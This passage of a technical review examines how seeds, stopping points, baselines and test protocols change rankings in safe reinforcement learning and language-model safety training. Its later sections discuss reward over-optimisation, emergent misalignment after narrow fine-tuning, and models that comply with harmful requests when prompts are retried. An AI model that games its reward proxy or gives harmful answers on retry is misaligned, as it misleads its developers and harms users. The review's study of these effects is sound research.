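| Humanoid | 20.1 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 19.2 ± 0.8 | 18.9 ± 0.8 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian kept mean cost within the limit on all three robots. TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the smallest excess in Safety Gym, exceeded the limit on two, so Lagrangian methods can't be ranked as a group. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, CPO was the only one of four methods to meet the limit on PointGoal1, but its return was very low. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that either CPO or Lagrangian methods are safer.

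### One configuration trained twice

Tetteh and Fleming documented several unstable results in one study. Their method extends PPO-Lagrangian with two signals from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. One signal gives the car extra reward during training when the rendered scene matches phrases about safe driving, and the other adjusts the Lagrange multiplier.

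One study compared a CLIP method with PPO-Lagrangian on the Easy, Medium and Hard levels of the MetaDrive simulator. Traffic gets denser and the map gets larger with each level. The main measure was the *catastrophe rate*, the share of test episodes with a cost above four times the limit, here 100. On Hard, with ten seeds per method, the CLIP method reduced the rate from 31.6% to 19.4%, a drop of 12.2 points (95% bootstrap interval 3.2 to 21.8). On Easy, it raised the rate by 18.7 points, and on Medium there was no detectable difference.

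They had also trained a second set of runs to test a different calibration of the CLIP signal. The calibration never took effect in MetaDrive, so the second set repeated the first by accident. The two sets' catastrophe rates differed by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard. None of these differences is statistically significant, but they are large compared with the claimed effect of 12.2 points. On the four Hard seeds in both sets, the difference was 11.5 points.

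The next table sets both sets against the same PPO-Lagrangian runs. Tetteh and Fleming's published figures are enough to work out the last row.

| Level | PPO-Lagrangian | CLIP method, first set | CLIP method, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Hard, all seeds | 31.6% | 19.4% | 27.6% |
| Hard, four shared seeds | 30.5% | 23.0% | 34.5% |

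On Medium, the CLIP method looks slightly worse than PPO-Lagrangian in the first set and better in the second. On the four shared Hard seeds, CLIP looks better in the first set and worse in the second. The second set's overall Hard figure is lower than 34.5% only because its fifth run had no catastrophes.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction of the Hard result is detectable but its size is imprecise. Even the direction is less certain if the second set is included. Over all 15 CLIP runs on Hard, the catastrophe rate is 22.1%, which is 9.5 points below PPO-Lagrangian's. A t-interval for that difference runs from a reduction of about 21 points to an increase of about 2, so it includes zero.

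Part of the reduction may also come from cars that do very little. On Hard, 28.6% of the CLIP method's episodes had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. These episodes were concentrated in two training runs.

Runs with and without the second signal, which adjusts the multiplier, also indicate how much results vary by chance. Tetteh and Fleming replayed the multiplier updates from 189 runs with the signal removed, and the multiplier never changed by more than 0.00036. Yet in one comparison on the FormulaOne driving task, three runs with the signal had a mean training cost of 41.4, while three without it had a mean of 27.5. A change that small could hardly have a systematic effect of 14 units of cost. More likely, it sent the runs down different paths, as a change of seed would. On an easier FormulaOne level, four of five pairs of identically configured reruns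 differed more than twofold in cost in at least one epoch.

### A gain that vanished under a new test

Before settling on their final test, Tetteh and Fleming used an earlier one with 20 episodes per run instead of 50. Traffic was random, the simulator kept running from one episode to the next, and the pool had 100 scenarios instead of 10,000. These are the catastrophe rates under both:

| Level | Earlier test: PPO-Lagrangian | Earlier test: CLIP method | Final test: PPO-Lagrangian | Final test: CLIP method |
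|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30.0% | 35.0% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 28.3% | 26.7% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

On Medium, the earlier test showed a catastrophe rate 15 percentage points lower for the CLIP method than for PPO-Lagrangian. A test that treats the 100 episodes per method as independent gives a p-value of about 0.025, but those episodes come from only five training runs per method. The difference disappeared in the final test because PPO-Lagrangian's rate fell from 41% to 26% while the CLIP method's hardly changed. On Hard, a negligible difference in the earlier test became the study's main result in the final one.

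The test protocol is one possible cause, but Tetteh and Fleming also trained new policies between the two tests and increased the number of Hard seeds from three to ten. Given the variation they report between seeds, two sets of five PPO-Lagrangian runs on Medium could easily differ by 8 points, and 15 would be unusual but possible. To isolate the effect of the protocol, they would have had to run the old policies through the new test.

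Which method did better on Medium also depends on the measure. In the final test, the CLIP method had a lower mean cost (129.9 against 176.4) but a slightly higher catastrophe rate.

### Two versions of the same baseline

On FormulaOne, Tetteh and Fleming had two sets of PPO-Lagrangian runs. One matched the CLIP method in making 40 passes over each batch of experience before collecting a new one. The other made ten. These are the results from the first 20 test episodes of each run:

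| PPO-Lagrangian baseline | Runs | Catastrophe rate of baseline | Catastrophe rate of CLIP method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, 40 passes | 2 | 2.5% | 8.0% | 5.5 points worse |
| Unmatched, 10 passes | 3 | 18.3% | 8.0% | 10.3 points better |

The same five CLIP runs therefore look either more dangerous or much safer than PPO-Lagrangian, depending on the baseline. The ranking by mean cost reverses in the same way. Over 50 episodes per run, mean cost was 22.1 for the CLIP method, 10.7 for the matched baseline and 108.6 for the unmatched one. A one-sided permutation test against the unmatched baseline gives p = 0.018, so a paper with only that baseline could have reported a significant safety improvement.

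The matched baseline is the fairer comparison, but it has only two runs, and its catastrophe rate of 2.5% is one episode in 40. The two baselines also have different seeds and starting multipliers (0.001 and 0). The starting multiplier can hardly matter, since the first update changes it by 0.035. The difference between the baselines could therefore come from the number of passes or the seeds, and five runs are too few to separate the two effects.

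CPO had a mean cost of 50.2 in the same test, so it looks safer than PPO-Lagrangian with 10 passes but less safe than PPO-Lagrangian with 40. If changing one setting can reverse the ranking, differences in tuning could also explain much of the contradiction between the 2017 and 2019 papers.

### The final epoch or the last ten

The order of methods on FormulaOne also depends on how many epochs the training cost covers. These figures include a second set of CPO runs and the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian, with a limit of 25:

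| Method | Runs | Final epoch | Mean of last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched | 2 | 20.9 | 41.4 |
| CLIP method | 5 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| PID version | 3 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| CPO | 2 | 23.0 | 26.5 |

PPO-Lagrangian has the lowest cost at the final epoch and by far the highest over the last ten epochs. Four of the six pairs of methods change order. Only the window differs between the two columns, so this is a reversal in the strict sense. All four methods meet the limit at the final epoch, but only two meet it over the last ten.

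The gap between PPO-Lagrangian's two figures suggests that training happened to end at a low point in the cost, but two runs are too few to be sure. The differences at the final epoch are much smaller than the variation between seeds, and Tetteh and Fleming decline to rank the methods.

### Low cost from cars that barely moved

None of these FormulaOne figures is good evidence of safe driving. The course has seven stages, each ending at a goal. In a separate test of 1,000 episodes from 20 runs, no car completed even the first stage. Reaching a goal earns a bonus of 10, and every method's average return was below 1.5.

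| Method | Mean cost | Distance travelled | Progress towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 342.0 | 5.69 | 2.29 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, unmatched | 85.8 | 3.47 | 1.05 |
| CPO | 38.9 | 2.23 | 0.53 |
| CLIP method | 15.7 | 2.31 | 0.40 |

A car that stays near the start meets few barriers. These policies earned almost nothing by driving, so they had little reward to lose by moving less, and the cost penalty probably made that the better option. Across the six methods tested, mean cost had a correlation of 0.99 with progress towards the goal, mostly because of plain PPO and the unmatched PPO-Lagrangian. Among the other four methods, the distances were similar but the costs still varied by a factor of 2.5, so movement doesn't explain every difference.

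The problem would not have been visible in the training log, because the logged returns include the CLIP bonus. Two variants of CPO with different CLIP rewards had logged returns of 21.6 and 63.9 at similar costs, but without the bonus their returns differed by less than 0.1. The five main CLIP runs had an average logged return of 31.8 over the last ten epochs, but only 0.06 when tested without the bonus.

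A storage error could have changed the ranking as well. One run of another variant stopped early and saved only its untrained starting policy, which had a mean cost of 307.9. Including that policy raises the variant's mean cost from 21.6 to 117.1, moving it from below CPO to above the unmatched PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming initially included the policy in their task test, then excluded it from the averages. An automatic check that every tested checkpoint differs from the starting policy would catch this kind of error.

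### Training cost that did not predict test cost

Tetteh and Fleming trained three runs per method for 1 million steps and three for 2 million on a Bullet-Safety-Gym task in which a car must reach a goal among puddles and a moving box. They tested each final policy for 200 episodes.

| Steps | Method | Final training cost | Mean test cost | Catastrophe rate in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | PPO-Lagrangian | 40.1 | 38.0 | 13.8% |
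| 1 million | CLIP method | 35.7 | 37.0 | 14.0% |
| 2 million | PPO-Lagrangian | 43.0 | 34.2 | 12.5% |
| 2 million | CLIP method | 25.6 | 32.3 | 11.3% |

After 2 million steps, the CLIP method's training cost was 17.4 lower than the other method's and just above the limit of 25. In the test, the difference shrank to 1.9, and both methods were clearly over the limit. Across all six runs per method, the catastrophe rates differed by half a percentage point, with an interval from 3.1 points in the CLIP method's favour to 1.9 points against it.

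The advantage may have disappeared because the test switched off random exploration, or because the training average includes earlier policies. On MetaDrive's Hard level, training and test costs ranked the methods in opposite orders. PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly lower training cost (40.9 against 43.8) but a higher test cost (149.8 against 105.1). Traffic there was random in training and fixed in the test, so the way of choosing actions was not the only change.

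### The PPO clip in CRAX

Some settings have nothing to do with safety but still affect which method wins. One is PPO's *clip* ε, which limits how much an update can gain from changing an action's probability. PPO stops rewarding an increase in a good action's probability once it reaches 30% above the old value if ε = 0.3, or 10% above if ε = 0.1.

Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three then overtook FOCOPS, which had been among the best methods on that task. Their rewards rose to about 2.4 to 3.2 times the original values, a far larger change than CRAX's uncertainty of about 30% on this task with ten seeds.

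This change in the ranking by reward comes from a training setting rather than a new reporting rule, but it still affects a safety benchmark that awards each task to the safe method with the highest reward. Cost was much less sensitive, and stayed near the limit for PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS under most of the settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried. They found that reward depended strongly on general learning settings like the clip and much less on the safety-specific ones. A paper that tunes only the safety settings of its baselines may therefore leave them well short of the reward they could reach.

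### How often comparisons reverse

None of these papers estimates how common reversals are, and a rate can't be calculated from these cases because they stand out for having changed. Estimating the rate would require sampling published comparisons without regard to their results and recomputing each one under several reporting rules. That requires the full training curves and checkpoints of every run, not just the final averages.

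A calculation can at least show how often chance alone would produce a disagreement. Suppose two teams each train n runs of both methods under identical rules. If the true difference between the methods is δ and the standard deviation between runs is σ, the teams disagree about which method is safer with probability

$$2\,\Phi(z)\,\big(1-\Phi(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

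where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. On MetaDrive's Hard level, catastrophe rates had a standard deviation of about 13 points between runs. The table uses that value with two possible true differences, the 9.5 points found over all 15 CLIP runs and a smaller one of 5:

| Runs per method | Teams disagree if the true difference is 9.5 points | If it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
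| 3 | 30% | 43% |
| 5 | 22% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% |
| 20 | 2% | 20% |

With five runs per method, more than one in five pairs of teams would disagree even about the larger difference. They could disagree more often if they also chose different baselines, windows or test protocols.

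## Stopping and reporting in the safety training of language models

Developers face the same choices when they train a language model to refuse harmful requests. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples or with feedback on the model's own answers. The model is the policy, and the other terms translate as follows:

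| Safe reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|
| Episode | One answer to one prompt |
| Layout | The prompt |
| Cost | 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, or a score from another model |
| Cost limit | Tolerated rate of harmful answers |
| Environment steps | Optimisation steps, or distance from the starting model |
| Agent that stands still | Model that refuses everything |

Safety Gym's simulator counts safety violations exactly, but only a person or another model can decide whether a language model's answer is harmful or helpful. Developers therefore train against an imperfect score, and longer training can raise that score while the answers get worse.

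### Reward over-optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines over-optimisation as when optimising the proxy first improves the true objective and then worsens it.

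Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models to score well on the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the score from the large model, the *gold reward*, rose and then fell.

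They measured the length of training by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a distance between the trained model π and the starting model π₀:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is a prompt and y an answer. With d = √KL, this curve fits the gold reward under reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α and β are constants for a given reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd*. The whole gain is gone at e·d*, about 2.7 times as far out. Without a penalty on distance, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold reward peaks after 1,000 steps, the formula implies that the model is back at its starting quality after about 2,700.

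The stopping point can also decide which of two methods looks better. These gold rewards follow from the formula with invented constants:

| KL from the starting model | Method A (α = 1.2, β = 0.5) | Method B (α = 1.0, β = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
| 36 | 1.82 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 1.94 |

Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, so the curves do not cross beyond d = 1, and the reward model with the smaller β stays ahead. Reversals like the one in the table occur only between methods that differ in more than reward model size.

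Stopping all methods at the same KL is not fair either. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 for 60,000 answers. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods.

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward based on the model's KL divergence from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, models at the same KL distance had the same gold reward regardless of the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other settings. Where it holds, tuning the penalty also tunes the stopping point.

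Later work found the same curve in direct alignment algorithms, which train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still names the 2022 study as its closest empirical predecessor, but points out that that study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so researchers cannot work out the right stopping point from the size of the data set.

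True reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every pair of answers correctly, so picking the best of more answers cannot lower the expected true reward. The same paper lists other possible curves, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement. In the last case, a developer who stops at the first drop would stop too early.

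Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each further round brings a smaller gain, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

*EvalStop* (2026) describes an automatic rule that ends a run after k consecutive declines on separate tests of the model's abilities and keeps the best checkpoint. In a simulator, it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs too early. In real runs, the false alarm rate depends on noise and on how often the developer tests. With k = 3, the rule stops a run when four consecutive readings are in falling order. If true quality is flat, readings are independent and any lower reading counts as a decline, each group of four has a 1 in 24 chance of falling in that order. A run with 20 readings contains 17 such groups, so it would average 0.7 false alarms. The best reading also overstates the saved checkpoint's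 quality, because picking the highest reading favors those that noise raised, just as picking the lowest of many cost readings gives a figure that is too low.

### Constrained preference training

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the Lagrangian approach to a 7-billion-parameter language model. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, with harmful answers scoring above zero on the cost model. They then used PPO to maximise the reward, with a Lagrange multiplier to limit the cost.

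Dai and colleagues first constrained the score of every answer, then constrained the average score instead, which reinforcement learning can handle more easily. The limit on the average was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. As in Safety Gym, a limit on the average does not determine how many individual answers may be harmful.

The published settings fix the three rounds at three, three and four epochs but include no rule for choosing among checkpoints, and the results describe one model per round. Annotators rated 53.08% of the starting model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model from the third round. The choice of checkpoint could hardly explain a drop of that size. That choice matters more for the comparison with seven fixed penalties on cost, where the differences are smaller. The multiplier responds to a moving average of the cost, which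 adds to the lag that makes costs swing.

The cost model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. Because of these errors, a language model can over-optimise the cost as well as the reward, by learning to give answers that the cost model wrongly rates as safe. The annotators' separate judgements guard against this, but a paper that reports only cost-model scores lacks that check.

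Several successors address the choice of the final model:

- The usual guarantees for multiplier methods do not cover the last policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that an optimistic method's last policy reaches an optimal solution in an idealised setting. For models with a limited set of parameters, the proof guarantees only that the last policy comes near one.
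- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. That avoids a swinging multiplier but brings back the question of how large the penalty should be.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) treats the choice of a policy as a statistical problem. Its selection step allows for the fact that a search through many candidates will turn up some that look safe by luck.

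### Stopping with the true labels

True labels can show when quality peaks even if a learned score cannot, but a method that is claimed to work without those labels should not use them to decide when to stop. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measured how much stopping based on true labels improves performance.

The study asks whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor, as future AI systems may have to learn from people who know less than they do. A small model labels the data, and a larger one trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

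$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on true labels is right 80% of the time, a strong model that reaches 70% when trained on the weak model's labels has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 50%.

When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the strong model began to copy the supervisor's errors. On the task of predicting human preferences, where training normally recovered only about 10% of the gap, stopping at the best point according to the true labels raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On 22 language tasks, the same rule gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than stopping at the best point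 according to the weak labels. In the example above, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy.

The paper says that this rule "cheats" and is not a valid method, and its main results do not use it. On the language tasks, training stopped according to accuracy on held-out weak labels. Training ran for a fixed five epochs on chess puzzles and one epoch on preference prediction. The paper also notes in a footnote that the best accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations were noisy, which is another instance of selection bias.

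The true labels still had some influence, because the researchers checked results against them many times while developing their methods. To limit this, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until late in the project. One of their methods, which rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, also made the stopping point less important. When the gap between the weak and strong models was large, this method cut the advantage of stopping by true labels rather than weak labels from 15 points to about 5.

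Theory supports the concern about stopping. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified network with plenty of data, that a strong model can learn the correctly labelled examples perfectly if training stops early. The proof does not cover later training, but in the paper's experiments, accuracy often fell after the early phase and settled at or below the weak supervisor's level.

Safety training raises a similar problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) had to find the proxy score beyond which true quality declines for one of the methods it compares. The researchers trained several models without a KL penalty, plotted their proxy scores against scores from a gold reward model, and chose the most cautious turning point. This is reasonable in a synthetic test, but a developer without a gold model would have to pay for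 human judgements instead. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of judgements, and the final test would need fresh prompts and judgements.

### Emergent misalignment across seeds and steps

In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably this happens in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two random seeds. Each fine-tuned model answered each of 240 prompts three times, and another model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 10.

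Five models showed a significant effect on at least one seed. The figures are the drop in average score relative to the version trained on secure code:

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (significant) | 4.42 (significant) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (significant) | 1.21 (significant) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 (significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 (significant) |
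| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 (significant) |

A study using only seed 100 would have found emergent misalignment in two of 12 models, and one using only seed 200 would have found it in five. But a result that is significant on one seed but not the other does not prove that the seeds differ. The sizes of the drops are more informative than the count of significant ones. Llama's drop of 0.99 was not significant, while Qwen3-30B's nearly equal drop of 1.00 was (p < 0.001).

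The significance tests also treat individual answers, rather than training runs, as the unit of analysis. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the mean drop across the two seeds is 3.74, but a t-interval over seeds runs from about −5 to 12, which includes zero. A real effect is still likely because the two seeds agree and the result replicated in GPT-4o.

For each misaligned run, Schreiber and Goldstein then looked for the last checkpoint with no significant drop. Training lasted about 40 steps. At the last safe checkpoint, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping early.

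The evidence for a usable stopping rule is weaker than that average suggests. The same benchmark was used to select the safe checkpoint and to judge it safe, and a statistically non-significant drop can still be real. The safe point also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a team that took its stopping step from the first run would have trained the second for twice as long as was safe. In the second run, the model had learned only 75% of the task by the safe point.

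The last safe checkpoint also depends on how safety is measured. For one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, it was step 36 on the alignment benchmark but step 3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. At step 3, the model had learned 6% of the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this with 90% of the task learned.

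*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. None produced a strong run with better general alignment at the same or a lower training loss (the error on the training examples). This result may be compatible with early stopping, because a model can perform a task almost perfectly while its loss is still falling. But it suggests that a model made safer by stopping early will have a higher training loss.

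Training data can also produce a misleading curve. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky and safe financial advice, and tested each checkpoint on 50 answers to each of eight questions. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the model, and a second round of risky advice no longer seemed to harm it. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. More seeds would not have revealed this, because every run would have used the same unbalanced data.

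The choice of questions can change the result even for a finished model. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original study of emergent misalignment found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked to show interesting behaviour, but 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance.

### Safety loss after ordinary fine-tuning

Harmless training data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two general-purpose data sets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs and tested it on 440 unsafe requests. A further experiment on answers a model had written itself brought the total to 150 checkpoints.

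Fine-tuning on the human-written data increased harmfulness in every case, regardless of the seed, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The smaller model, which is from the Llama family, fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another after four epochs on Dolly. If five equally safe models each answered 440 requests, chance in the tests alone would produce an average gap of up to about 5 percentage points between the highest and lowest scores. The 9-point gap exceeds that, but it is the largest of many that Fraser and colleagues examined.

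They also varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next word. For the Llama models, average harmfulness was higher at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have concluded the opposite.

Very small tests make it impossible to tell training noise from test noise. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two runs of one defence against harmful fine-tuning, with identical settings. After the attack, one model refused two of ten harmful prompts and the other refused four. The paper's combined resilience score was 72 for the first run and 81 for the second. If both models had a true refusal rate of 30%, the difference between their counts would have a standard deviation of about two answers, so these results are consistent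 with two equally safe models, but also with a large real difference. The paper lists a bigger test set and several seeds as the first improvements to make.

Figures from the training log can mislead here, as they do in robotics. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Portuguese-language model safer by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. The usual training measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to two complete answers supplied to it. But when the model writes its own answer, the first word largely determines whether it refuses, and the measure does not test which first word the model chooses.

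### Repeated answers to the same prompt

A model that refuses a request once may comply on the next attempt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had answers with different labels.

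The next table gives the share of prompts whose label changed across the five seeds at a single temperature:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 20.1% | 22.8% |

Llama is more consistent than Qwen 3 at temperature 0 but less consistent at temperature 1.0. Labels changed even at temperature 0, partly because of GPU arithmetic and partly because the judging model gave different labels to the same text. Across all 20 answers from Llama, labels changed for 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with another.

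For Llama, a single answer at temperature 1.0 matched the majority label 90.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% at temperature 0. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when combining temperatures. This advice is for determining how a model usually responds to a particular prompt. One answer per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate of harmful answers, and for a fixed budget, adding prompts usually improves that estimate more than repeating them does.

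Repetition matters most if users can try again. Suppose model A always complies with 5% of harmful prompts and never with the rest, while model B complies with every prompt 4% of the time:

| Attempts per prompt | Model A: prompts with a harmful answer | Model B: prompts with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 5% | 34% |
| 20 | 5% | 56% |

Model B looks slightly safer than Model A with one attempt and far less safe with ten. Benchmark developers should therefore state how many attempts they allow and whether they report the average over answers or the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer. Larsen's data suggest that real models are a mixture of A and B. Most prompts got the same label every time, but requests for copyrighted text were especially unpredictable.

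### System cards and the model they describe

Developers publish safety results for a new model in a *system card*. Readers need to know which version of the model produced each result, because a model changes during training and may be released in several forms.

Recent cards cover more than one form of the same model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes them as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to selected partners. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki, most of the card's evaluations describe Mythos 5. Mythos 5's rate of harmful answers in those fields and its scores on restricted tasks may be higher than what a user of Fable 5 would see. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review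 of the card for the next versions, explains that those two are also the same model, with classifiers added to Fable.

OpenAI takes a similar approach in its card for GPT-5.5, as quoted by the unofficial blog 4o4-ai. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model with more parallel computation for each answer. OpenAI ran the default evaluations on GPT-5.5 and generally treats the safety results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version. That is plausible for the model's general behaviour, but the extra computation may change the rate of harmful answers.

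*Snapshots* are checkpoints with different weights, unlike configurations, which share one set of trained weights. A result from an earlier snapshot can be out of date even if the model's name has not changed. In an unusually plain disclosure, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that three of its tests used intermediate checkpoints from before the final safety training, with four to six questions per test and no repeated seeds. The paper argues that the finding carries over because the later training started from the same weights and used the same prompt format, but it acknowledges that nobody remeasured the figures on the final model.

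If a developer tests several snapshots of a model and reports the highest score, that score tends to be too high because the measurements are noisy. This errs on the side of caution in a test of dangerous abilities, but makes the model look safer than it is in a test of refusals. The clearest practice is to report the final model's result as the main figure and list the snapshots' results separately.

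Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that the coding scores in the Fable 5 card are averages over five trials. The trials are five tests of one trained model, not five training runs.

### Substitutes for repeated frontier training

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes so much hardware and time to train that five runs would cost about five times as much and leave the developer with four models it has no use for. Even in research on small models, Fraser and colleagues note, high computing costs mean that most fine-tuning experiments run only once. Cheaper experiments can capture parts of the variation:

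| Substitute | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | Choice of words | All of training |
| Several late checkpoints of one run | Stage of training, choice of words | Starting weights, seed, earlier training |
| Repeated fine-tuning of one model | Fine-tuning seed, choice of words | The initial training on text |
| Repeated training of a small model | Potentially every stage | The method, but at a smaller size |

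Small models make it practical to repeat the whole training run. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a constrained form of RLHF on a model with only 70 million parameters and reports the mean and standard deviation over five seeds. This is a good way to find out whether an algorithm is stable, but the results may not carry over to large models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned on both seeds, and the smallest showed almost no effect, so repeating the experiment with only the smallest models would have missed the problem, no matter how many seeds were used.

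Evaluating *late checkpoints* requires no extra training and shows whether the published figure depends on the exact stopping point. Because they come from the same run, late checkpoints usually resemble each other more than separate runs do. If harmfulness is still rising, as it was in some of Fraser and colleagues' models, the differences between checkpoints reflect that trend as well as noise. None of the studies described here compares the spread over late checkpoints with the spread over repeated runs of a large model, so they provide no factor for converting one into the other.

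Repeated fine-tuning is the most useful substitute for safety training because it repeats the stage that developers use to change refusals. It is feasible even for very large models. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated it on a 671-billion-parameter model by training only a small set of added weights for about 40 steps. A developer's full safety training is much longer, so repeating a short version may still understate how much the results of full training vary.

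If the stages contribute independently, the variance of a measured rate of harmful answers is

$$\sigma_{\text{initial}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{fine-tuning}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answers}}^2}{m}$$

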